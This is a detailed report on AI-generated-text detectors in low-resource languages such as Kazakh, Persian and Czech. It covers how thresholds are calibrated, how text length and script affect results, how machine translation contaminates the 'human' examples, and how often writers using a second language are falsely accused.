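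The detectors performed worse mainly on short posts. On Slovenian news, the best fine-tuned detectors all had an AUROC of at least 0.989, while on social media the best ranged from 0.848 to 0.931. Human-written news articles in the benchmark averaged 115 words. Human-written posts averaged only nine, which is closer to the length of a brief justification for a preference label.

The table also shows that a closely related training language is not always the better choice. Detectors trained on Croatian alone did worse on Slovenian, a close relative, than those trained on German alone. Lucas and colleagues, however, found that transfer within a language family scored higher on average (66.6%) than transfer between families (51.2%), and that sharing a script helped by a similar amount. But they measured this on real and fake news, and signs of false news may carry over between languages differently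 from signs of machine writing. A team building a detector for an under-served language should test several combinations of training languages on local text.

Annotators may also try to disguise machine text. When Macko and Kopal replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, XLM-R's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.52, but a simple character check can find such letters. In *CEAID*, paraphrasing the texts with another language model slightly improved the fine-tuned detectors' AUROC, possibly because the paraphrases were often much longer than the originals and gave the detectors more text to analyse. In DetectRL-X, however, paraphrasing was the hardest test for the two best classifiers.

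### Translating into English first

Translating a submission into English and running an English detector might avoid the transfer problem. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested this on 14 detectors in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. Nine researchers supplied nine new texts in English and nine in Bosnian, Czech, German, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish or Swedish. They translated the second set into English with DeepL or Google Translate.

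The tools recognised the English texts as human in 94% of cases, but the translated ones in only 69%. Check For AI recognised all nine English texts and none of the translated ones, while Turnitin recognised all 18. Some of the failures were uncertain results rather than classifications as AI, because Weber-Wulff and colleagues counted a result as correct only if the tool rated the text at least 80% human. Nine texts per group are too few for precise error rates, and all the tools date from early 2023.

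Detectors probably flag machine-translated text because a translation system is itself a model that chooses probable words, so the English text reflects its word choices as well as the author's ideas. This still applies to newer tools. Weber-Wulff and colleagues similarly conclude that machine translation leaves traces of AI in human writing. A detector can therefore flag an honest annotator's work because the team machine-translated it.

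Translation also removes useful evidence, such as a chatbot's wrong word endings. Macko and Kopal cite two further studies of Czech and Slovak in which a multilingual detector was less accurate on translated text than on the original. All these languages have good translation tools. For a language with poor ones, translation would add more errors to the English text.

### Commercial detectors on Persian

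Some companies sell detectors that accept many languages directly. Shamsi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, ZeroGPT and GPTZero, on Persian in *Evaluating AI Text Detection Tools for Distinguishing Human-Written from AI-Generated Abstracts*. They took 70 abstracts published in library science journals in 2016 and 2017, before ChatGPT existed. They then gave other articles from the same journals to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, and had each model write 70 abstracts.

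ZeroGPT rated only one of the 70 human abstracts as at least 80% human, and GPTZero rated none that high. Many of the other scores fell in the middle, so the tools did not label all the remaining abstracts as AI-written. The number of abstracts each tool rated as more than 80% AI can be calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Detector | Human abstracts flagged | Machine abstracts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
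|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 47 of 70 (67%) | 191 of 210 (91%) | 1.4 |
| GPTZero | 6 of 70 (9%) | 17 of 210 (8%) | 0.9 |

If 5% of submissions are machine-made, a ZeroGPT flag raises the probability that a text is machine-made to only about 7%, although ZeroGPT would look excellent in a test that used only machine text. A GPTZero flag provides essentially no evidence either way.

Shamsi and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned mainly from English, and that Persian abstracts resemble machine text because they use standard structures and set phrases. The study cannot separate these explanations because it covers only one academic field. It does show that a detector can mistake human text for machine text, the opposite error from that of Binoculars, which labelled nearly all text as human in many languages.

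At the time, GPTZero listed Persian as supported but was still training its system on it. The company reports false-positive rates of 1% or less in 21 languages, based on its own tests of 33,800 documents. Persian is not one of the 21, and the only African language included is Arabic. Before relying on a commercial detector, a team should ask for its error rates in the language concerned and check them on text it knows people wrote.

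### When the "human" examples are machine-translated

Researchers usually take human-written examples from web text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This rules out text from ChatGPT but not from translation tools, which have been free online since 1997. In a low-resource language, much of the older web text may be machine-translated.

The main evidence comes from Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They took pairs of translated sentences from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020, and joined pairs that shared a sentence. For example, an English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair with the same English sentence formed a group of three. The resulting dataset had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

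Translations of the same sentence scored 74.5 on an automatic quality measure when they came in groups of two languages, and 68.3 in groups of eight or more. Professional translators are unlikely to translate the same trivial sentence badly into eight languages, so Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the large groups. Translated sentences belonged to groups averaging 8.6 languages in the ten lowest-resource languages and 4.0 in the ten highest-resource ones. This suggests that machines produced most of the translated text in the lowest-resource languages, and that this text made up a large fraction of all web text in those languages.

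The last step is less certain than the first. Thompson and colleagues measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and could not calculate what share of all text in the 36 lowest-resource languages was translated. Their findings also don't cover languages that translation tools did not support. These languages may have cleaner human text, if they have enough text at all.

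Ozaman provides more recent evidence from Kazakh. In a manual check of 100 automatically filtered passages, about a third of the supposedly human ones were still defective, and only 6 of the 13 from educational pages were valid. Some read like machine translation and may not have been written by people. One person checked the passages and could see each one's supposed origin, so the exact share of defective passages is uncertain.

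If translated text is wrongly labelled as human-written in the training data, a detector learns to classify it that way. It may then pass text from an annotator who pastes the output of a translation tool, or who has a chatbot write in English and translates the result. Similar topics can make this worse. Much of the mass-translated material that Thompson and colleagues examined was generic advice, such as how to be taken more seriously at work, and annotators often have to answer similar questions.

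During testing, wrong labels distort the false-positive rate. Suppose a fifth of the "human" test texts are really machine translations, and a detector flags 1% of the genuine texts and 30% of the translated ones. Its measured false-positive rate is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%,

even though it wrongly flags only 1% of what people wrote. A team that raises the threshold to bring the measured rate down to 1% will miss more machine text for no good reason. If the detector had instead learned to treat translations as human, its measured rate would look fine and the problem would stay hidden.

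Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering out sentences that have counterparts in many other languages. The developers of ParaCrawl, another web collection, told Thompson's team that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of the translated pairs ParaCrawl had collected in low-resource languages. Such filters can clean a large training set. For calibration, where a few bad texts can move the threshold, writing that the detector's developers have watched people produce is safer.

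## Thresholds, text length and script: an audit of detectors on Kazakh

In October 2026, Ozaman published a study that tested ready-made detectors, probability-based detectors and newly trained classifiers on the same Kazakh texts. Because of this shared test set, the study can separate causes of failure that other benchmarks mix together. It also tests a fix for most of them.

Kazakh is a low-resource language with many speakers. Kazakhstan has more than 21 million people, but ISSAI (2026), an AI research institute at Nazarbayev University, puts Kazakh's share of web content at 0.035%. Estonian's share is nearly five times as large, although Estonia has only 1.3 million people.

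### The texts

The human half of the benchmark consists of 3,811 passages that were online before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Nearly all are between 120 and 320 words long. They come from Kazakh Wikipedia, 27 news outlets, general web pages, and student reports and essays posted on 68 educational sites.

The other half consists of 5,597 passages from nine generators. Language models wrote 3,363 of these outright. The rest include human openings that a model continued, human texts that a model polished, and machine translations from Russian. Four generators supplied training examples for the classifiers: two small Gemini models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B. Ozaman kept four others out of training to test whether detectors could recognise text from unfamiliar models. Two of these, KazLLM and Sherkala, are adapted to Kazakh. The ninth generator only produced translations.

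Ozaman assigned whole topics to either training or testing, which left 1,530 human passages for the test. The study also cleaned both halves identically, because some generators leave traces unrelated to language. An unusual hyphen character appeared in 41.7% of gpt-oss-120b's outputs and in almost no human text, so a detector could have scored well by checking for it.

The human passages are the weakest part of the design. Ozaman, the study's only author, manually checked a sample and found about a third of it defective. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 100 passages using the same instructions, it agreed with Ozaman on 79% of them, so a second human checker might have reached a rather different figure.

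### Which commercial detectors accept Kazakh

Turnitin's AI detector covers seven languages, none of them Kazakh, and returns no report for any other. GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram did not list Kazakh on their support pages either when Ozaman checked on 11 October 2026.

Antiplagiat-Kazakhstan, a local company, sells a detector for Kazakh. Its product page, *Rising value of science and education*, lists Kazakh, Russian and English as supported languages and offers AI-text detection. Ozaman quotes the company's claim that it has "reduced to 1%" the false positives on Kazakh. The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Kazakh Universities* (2026) reports that universities have bought the detector on a large scale since 2025, and that one medical university signed a contract for about $27,000. The education ministry has warned that such tools cannot serve as indisputable proof of misconduct.

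Ozaman tested no commercial product because the companies offer no free way to run thousands of texts and, in the study's view, researchers should notify a vendor before publishing results about it. The 1% claim may be true, but there is no independent evidence for it.

### Free detectors trained on English

An institution without a Kazakh detector can still download an English one. Ozaman ran five popular ones at their default threshold of 0.5.

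| Detector | Human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Machine passages flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 11.8% | 22.7% | 9.9% | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 35.2% | 1.4 |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 68.6% | 1.2 |
| TMR | 81.4% | 70.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% | 0.6 |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | none |

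TMR flags human passages more often than machine ones, so its flag is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. HC3 flags nothing, so it has a perfect false-positive rate but detects no machine text. The defective human passages do not explain the false flags, because TMR flagged 28 of the 33 human passages that passed the author's final check, and Fakespot flagged nine.

Misplaced thresholds do not explain the detectors' failures either. Ozaman reset each detector to flag 1% of a separate set of Kazakh human passages. None then caught more than 1.3% of machine text, while four of the five flagged between 1.6% and 2.5% of the human test passages. The detectors probably fail because their encoders were trained mainly on English.

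### The choice of scoring model

Probability-based detectors made the opposite error. With thresholds set on Kazakh human text, those in the table below flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new human passages, roughly as intended, but missed most machine text. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the share of machine passages caught, for text from the four generators that also supplied training examples.

| Scoring model | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
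|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.931 / 50.3% | 0.761 / 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 / 3.6% | 0.814 / 16.5% |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.731 / 0.9% | 0.808 / 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.509 / 1.3% | 0.475 / 1.5% |

Neither formula is consistently better, and both perform at chance with the Qwen model. Even the 50.3% may overstate performance, because Google built Gemma from the technology behind Gemini, and Gemini models wrote many of the machine passages.

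A version of mGPT with extra training on Kazakh has the same architecture and tokeniser as the original, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training. Using the Kazakh version as the scoring model raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.808 to 0.849, but the share of machine text caught at a 1% false-positive rate stayed at about 10%. More training on a language can therefore improve the overall ranking without better separating the most machine-like human texts from machine text, and those human texts determine where the 1% threshold falls.

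### A near-perfect ranking with a bad threshold

Ozaman fine-tuned mDeBERTa and XLM-R on the Kazakh training passages, and both reached an AUROC of 0.998. At the default threshold, mDeBERTa caught every machine passage from the familiar generators. It also flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words.

Much of the trouble with short texts seems to come from the training data. Ozaman prompted the generators for 150, 200 or 250 words, but all of them tended to write less. Of the machine outputs, 18.5% were under 120 words, against 0.5% of human passages, so the classifier could learn that a short text is probably machine-made. An experiment with the two Kazakh-adapted models, Sherkala and KazLLM, supports this. Sherkala writes the shortest texts of all the generators, and when Ozaman added both models' output to the training data, the share of 50-word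 human excerpts flagged as machine-written at the default threshold rose to 82.2%.

The AUROC of 0.998 also somewhat overstates how well the classifier recognizes machine text. A simple statistical model using only 23 surface features, such as variation in sentence length and the frequency of digits, reached 0.979. The human passages are extracts from published pages, while the machine passages are short, complete compositions, so a classifier can partly succeed by distinguishing extracts from complete texts. Annotators' answers would be harder to distinguish from chatbots' answers because both are complete.

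With its threshold calibrated, mDeBERTa also flagged only 7.9% of machine translations from Russian, so an annotator who wrote in Russian and used a translation tool would usually go undetected. The classifier flagged 7.7% of human passages that a model had polished, about ten times the rate for unpolished ones. A team that permits polishing would therefore wrongly accuse some people who had followed its rules.

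### Why a threshold depends on length

Short texts cause trouble even for a detector that has never seen a training example. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out the reason for detectors whose score is an average over tokens. An average of few tokens varies more than an average of many, so human scores spread out as texts get shorter and more of them cross a fixed threshold. If a detector has a false-positive rate of α on texts of n₀ tokens, its rate on texts of n tokens is

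1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations between the human average and the threshold. When α is 1%, z is 2.33. For texts a quarter as long, the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations from the human average, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 12.2%.

The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. That holds for Binoculars in Janga and Zhan's English tests, where a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token human texts flagged 29.4% of 10-token ones. It does not hold for plain log-likelihood, the measure behind perplexity. The scoring model has little context at the start of a text and assigns low probability to most words, which makes short texts look human. With log-likelihood, the false-positive rate fell to 1.0%, but the detector missed more machine text. A team therefore can't assume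 which way a threshold will err on short answers.

Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false-positive rate back to 5% at every length, but short texts still contained too little evidence for reliable detection. With these thresholds, Binoculars caught 59.1% of machine texts at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return "insufficient evidence" at lengths where it catches too few machine texts to be useful. A one-sentence justification for a preference label would usually fall in that range.

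### Models built for Kazakh

ISSAI trained KazLLM on more than 150 billion tokens of Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. Annotators could run such a model themselves, and a detector trained on text from global chatbots may not recognise its output. With a calibrated threshold, mDeBERTa caught at least 96.8% of the test passages from every global generator, including the two it had not been trained on, but only 40 of 85 from KazLLM (47.1%) and 47 of 75 from Sherkala (62.7%).

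The study can't show that a model which knows Kazakh better writes more like a Kazakh speaker. Both models are small, both derive from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Ozaman ran both with settings that discourage repetition. Any of these could have made the difference. At the default threshold, mDeBERTa caught about 85% of each model's passages. Their scores were mostly high, but fell short of the stricter threshold needed to protect honest writers.

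Adding the two models' output to the training data raised detection only to 76.5% for KazLLM and 80.0% for Sherkala. The gain shrank when Ozaman also trained the classifier on Latin script. With all the length repairs added as well, the classifier caught only 64.8% of text from the familiar global generators.

### Text in the planned Latin alphabet

Kazakh uses Cyrillic, but the government plans to switch to a Latin alphabet. The 2021 version of that alphabet has 31 letters, according to The Astana Times' *How Kazakhstan’s Writing System Evolved Through History*. Officials first planned the switch for 2025 but postponed it. They have not set a new date and are still refining the alphabet, according to Hronika.kz's *Kazakhstan Yet to Set Timeline for Transition to Latin Script* (2026).

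A dishonest annotator could already use the new alphabet, because a simple program can convert one script to the other. When Ozaman converted both human and machine passages, mDeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.384, worse than guessing. Of 20 detectors tested without any adjustment for script, 17 caught at most 0.5% of the converted machine text. The other three caught more only by also flagging 15% to 85% of the converted human text.

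A subtler way to evade detection is to replace some Cyrillic letters with Latin ones that look the same. Replacing 10% of the eligible letters cut mDeBERTa's detection rate from 99.0% to 63.3%. Such letters are not proof of cheating, because about 5% of the human-written passages already contained some, most often a Latin "i" in place of the identical Cyrillic letter.

### What each repair gains and costs

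Ozaman applied a series of repairs to mDeBERTa, each on top of the last. "Familiar generators" are the four in the training data.

| Configuration | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Caught, familiar generators | Caught, 50-word machine excerpts | Caught, KazLLM | Caught, Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 85.9% | not given |
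| + calibrated threshold | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| + script conversion | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| + training on mixed scripts | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 95.7% | 48.2% | 99.7% |
| + length-matched training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 94.2% | 48.2% | 99.7% |
| + a threshold for each length | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 67.3% | 45.9% | 99.2% |
| + Binoculars | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 41.1% | 57.6% | 85.2% |

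Calibrating the threshold does the most to protect honest writers from being wrongly flagged. Ozaman set the threshold to flag 1% of 391 human passages on topics the classifier had not trained on. At that threshold, the classifier still easily caught long texts from familiar generators, because nearly all of them scored close to 1, but it missed more short machine texts and more text from the Kazakh-adapted models.

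Script conversion turns Latin text back into Cyrillic and replaces lookalike letters before the text reaches the classifier. It needs no retraining and leaves ordinary Cyrillic text unchanged. The 99.0% in the table is probably optimistic because another program had produced the Latin text using fixed rules, which made the conversion easier to reverse. People who type Kazakh in Latin letters often use informal spellings, which the study did not test.

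Together, the next three repairs left the figures for Cyrillic text much the same as after script conversion, apart from a higher false-positive rate on full-length text that may be chance. Ozaman first converted some of the training passages to Latin script and added lookalike letters to others. This made the classifier itself robust to script, but it flagged more short human texts. Ozaman then shortened half of the human training passages to match the machine ones, which weakened the link between brevity and machine writing, and finally set separate thresholds for texts of about 50 and 100 words. The separate thresholds accounted for most of the drop in false positives on short text. With them but without length-matched training, the detector flagged 1.5% of short human texts instead of 1.3%, and caught 79.4% of short machine texts instead of 67.3%.

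The last repair flags a text if either mDeBERTa or Binoculars does. The two make different mistakes, and Binoculars caught about 45% of the Kazakh-adapted models' passages that mDeBERTa missed. But either detector can wrongly flag human writing, so both need stricter thresholds to keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%. As a result, detection rose for KazLLM and fell for everything else except Sherkala. Of 160 passages from the two Kazakh-adapted models, the combination caught 27 that mDeBERTa missed and missed 14 that mDeBERTa caught, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.06).

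The combination's stronger advantage may be stability. The classifier gives many machine texts, and a few human ones, almost the same score just below 1, so a slight change in the threshold can make it miss a large share of machine text. When Ozaman repeatedly resampled the data and set the threshold again, the calibrated classifier's detection rate for the two Kazakh-adapted models ranged from 8% to 80%, while the combination's ranged from 55% to 77%.

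Ozaman released the combination as its detector. Whether it suits an annotation team depends on which chatbots the annotators use. ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 94% of chatbot traffic in Kazakhstan, according to figures that Ozaman cites. That share favours the simpler calibrated classifier with script conversion, but the study tested only lighter or open models from OpenAI and Google, not the ones most people use.

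Ozaman also developed the repairs on the same human passages used for testing and chose the final configuration after seeing test results, so its test figures are probably too good. The 391 passages set aside for calibration give a fairer estimate when each topic is judged with thresholds set on the other topics. Measured this way, the released detector flagged 1.5% of human passages and 2.3% of 50-word excerpts, and caught 89.0% of text from familiar generators.

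### Calibrating on the wrong kind of human text

A threshold reliably gives its intended false-positive rate only on writing that resembles the calibration text. None of the 391 passages came from the educational sites, although universities would run student essays through the detector. Other studies suggest that such a mismatch can change the rate a great deal. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, thresholds that flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, all from before modern chatbots. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar spread within Russian. When researchers held out one genre at a time, their detector flagged 4% of human news articles and 31% of human texts written for search engines.

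Setting one threshold on several genres pooled together hides the differences between their false-positive rates but doesn't remove them. Janga and Zhan set a log-likelihood threshold to flag 5% of 50-token human texts from three English collections combined, and it flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of the news. *NormDetect* (2026) recommends checking a calibrated threshold on a second set of human documents, because a threshold that meets its target overall can still flag far more people in one section of a website. An annotation team can do the equivalent by calibrating on answers to its own tasks and then checking the false-positive rate for each task separately.

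### How much human writing a 1% claim needs

Suppose a vendor runs a detector on n human texts and it flags none. If its true false-positive rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. With 30 texts and no flags, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. To support a claim of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the vendor needs 299 texts with no flags, or about 473 with one flag.

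Even a good detector can fail such a test. One with a real false-positive rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 299 human texts. A vendor who wants to prove a rate below 1% should therefore plan for a much larger sample and allow for some flags.

Setting a threshold takes more text than checking an existing one. The table compares the two. Its last column comes from simulations by Janga and Zhan, except in the row for 391.

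| Human texts | Highest plausible rate if a test flags none | Range of true rates after calibrating to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | no valid threshold |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.02% to 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.4% |
| 391 | 0.8% | 0.4% to 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.3% to 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.6% to 1.4% |

The range for 391 texts is Ozaman's. One per cent of 391 is about four passages, so the threshold depends on a few unusual texts, and a different sample would have moved it. The average true rate is also 1.3%, not 1%, as expected if the threshold sits at about the fifth-highest human score. The 391 scores divide the scale into 392 gaps, a new human text is equally likely to land in any of them, and five lie above the fifth-highest score, which gives 5/392, or 1.3%. Janga and Zhan place the threshold more cautiously. With 391 texts, they would use the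 third-highest score, which gives an average true rate of 0.8%.

All of this assumes independent texts, which an annotation team can rarely get. Ten annotators who each write 30 answers under supervision produce 300 texts, enough to support a 1% claim if the texts were independent. But false positives can cluster by writer, so the bound for a new recruit depends on how many people the team has tested. If the detector flags none of the ten, the same formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar writers whose style would trigger it.

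## False accusations against people writing in a second language

The best-known complaint about AI-text detectors is that they mistake the English of non-native speakers for machine writing. The evidence for this covers only part of what annotators in low-resource languages write. For example, an annotator might write answers in Zulu, their first language, and then justify preference labels in English because the team's reviewers don't read Zulu. A detector may flag the justifications because a learner's simple English can resemble a chatbot's. It may also flag the Zulu answers, even though the annotator is fully competent in Zulu, because it was trained on too little of the language. The native writers in Ozaman's Kazakh audit faced this second problem.

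The two risks need different remedies. A better English detector could make the justifications safer to check but would do nothing for the answers.

### The study that started the debate

In March 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT and Originality.AI, for their paper *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They collected 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). All the TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them.

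On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. If 5% of submissions were machine-written and a detector caught all of them, about half of its flags would be correct at the American false-positive rate, but only 8% would be correct at the TOEFL rate.

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. A team that acts on a flag from any of several detectors will therefore accuse more honest writers than a team that runs one. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured this effect in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, using 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. In total, 11.9% of the abstracts were flagged by at least one detector.

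Liang and colleagues blamed the false flags on low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the text. Learners tend to know fewer words and use simpler sentences, so their next word is easier to guess. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. The researchers found a similar pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English is not the native language wrote more predictable abstracts, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.035) and country is only a rough guide to first language.

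To test the explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and perplexity rose. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the flag rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The first half of this experiment is more convincing than the second. The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often even though a chatbot had just edited them, so vocabulary must have mattered a great deal. The second half is ambiguous because the detectors may have picked up traces of ChatGPT's rewriting as well as the simpler words. Having people simplify the essays by hand would separate these two effects.

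### What else differed between the essays

One group of writers was writing for an English exam and the other for American schools, so the groups differed in more than their first language. TOEFL candidates may rely on memorised openings and stock phrases, which would make their essays predictable whatever their first language. The TOEFL essays also came from a single Chinese forum, so they provide little evidence about people whose first language is Swahili or Quechua.

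Writing conditions alone can change detector scores. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, language models wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, each worded several ways, from a neutral brief to an instruction to avoid typical features of machine text. Changing the wording shifted the scores of all four detection methods, three in one direction and one in the other, although the same models had written the texts. This experiment can't show how much of the gap between the TOEFL and American essays came from the task. A fairer comparison would have native and non-native speakers answer the same question under the same conditions.

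Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The gap between 61% and 5% is too large to be due to chance, but later detectors may behave differently.

### The Czech replication

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech. It compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. It also compared 29 essays by advanced learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

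Al Ali and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B to measure average surprisal per token, which they call entropy. The learners' essays averaged 3.48 and the native children's 3.19, so the learners' writing was less predictable. The choice of model does not explain why this reverses the 2023 study's result. When they ran the same model on that study's English essays, the non-native writers' essays were still more predictable, averaging 2.50 against 2.99 for the native writers' essays.

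They then tested three types of detector. The first was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words and ignores their order. The second was a fine-tuned version of RobeCzech, a Czech encoder, and the third was Plagramme, a commercial product. The table gives the average surprisal of each set of human texts and the share that each detector flagged.

| Czech texts | Average surprisal | Naive Bayes | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
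|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners | 3.48 | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Essays by native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Essays by advanced learners | 2.97 | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Essays by native speakers aged 16–18 | 2.85 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 2.34 | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

No detector consistently flagged learners more often than native speakers, but small differences could have gone unnoticed. Plagramme's 2.0% is two essays out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. There were even fewer advanced essays, and most were by people who spoke another Slavic language, which may have helped them write like native speakers.

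The first version of the RobeCzech detector seemed biased, flagging 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the native children's. The cause was a non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space and appeared only in the native children's essays. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector flagged 57.6% of the native children's essays, a higher rate than for the learners. They then retrained the detector with random characters added to its training texts, which produced the figures in the table. Teams that compare groups of writers should clean all the texts the same way first, because differences in software may otherwise affect the results.

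### Simple words and mistakes pull in opposite directions

Al Ali and colleagues explain their result by two features of learners' writing. A limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while spelling and grammar mistakes make it less predictable. They think vocabulary matters more in English and mistakes matter more in Czech, where words take many endings, so learners have more chances to choose the wrong one.

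A learner's grammatical mistake can raise surprisal by more than a simple word choice lowers it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a learner picks a common word with a probability of 0.2 where a native speaker would have chosen one with a probability of 0.01. Surprisal falls by ln(0.2/0.01), or 3.0. If the learner then gets an ending wrong, and the probability of that word drops from 0.1 to 0.001, surprisal rises by ln(0.1/0.001), or 4.6.

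If this explanation is right, detectors that measure predictability are most likely to wrongly flag learners who write simply and correctly. A spell-checker could increase an honest annotator's chance of being flagged, because it removes the mistakes but leaves the simple vocabulary.

*Style as a Confound* tests how correcting a text affects AI detection, using 135,389 pairs of documents. Each pair contains a text by a non-native English speaker, usually academic, and a version edited by a native speaker at the company Wordvice. Both versions have the same author and subject, which removes most of the confounds in the 2023 study. The table shows the share of documents from before ChatGPT that each of five of the 13 detectors flagged.

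| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability-based | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Probability-based | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Probability-based | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |

Editing by a native speaker raised the false-positive rates of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, as we would expect if corrections make text more predictable. It lowered MAGE's rate, and MAGE's scores fell further the more heavily the editor had revised the document. These detectors therefore do not simply penalise non-native English, because editing should then have lowered every rate. An annotator who pays for careful editing may be safer with one detector and worse off with another.

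The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it can't measure the gap between native writers and non-native ones. It also rescaled every detector's scores and applied the same threshold of 0.5, and calibrated thresholds would change the rates. One of its three authors works for Wordvice.

### When the type of text matters more than the writer

The Czech thesis abstracts show how much the type of writing can affect a detector's results. The naive Bayes detector flagged 80.2% of them, although all were written before ChatGPT. Its training examples of human writing came from newspapers, magazines and books, and it probably treated the standard vocabulary of academic prose as a sign of AI text. The abstracts were also far more predictable than the essays. Their average surprisal differed from that of native children's essays by 0.85, almost three times the difference of 0.29 between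 native and non-native essays.

Plagramme flagged only 4% of the same abstracts, so formal prose does not have to cause false positives. A detector can learn to recognise such prose as human if its human-written training texts include enough of it. The same should apply to preference justifications, which have their own conventions, such as "Answer A is clearer and more complete".

*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) argues that the two problems combine in academics who write in a second language, because they depend heavily on the set phrases of their field. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The study examined one author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged, and it used a simulation that counted features such as formulaic language instead of real detectors.

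Predictability may also matter less to newer detectors. Al Ali and colleagues found at most a weak correlation, on average, between a text's surprisal and the scores of their three detectors. But *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained classifiers mostly measure how typical a text is, much as probability-based ones do. Both could be true if a text can be typical in ways that one small scoring model does not capture.

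### Sixteen detectors and 41,743 school essays

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of English learners and other writers. The researchers ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Both groups attended American schools and wrote persuasive essays, so the comparison is much closer than the one between TOEFL candidates and eighth-graders.

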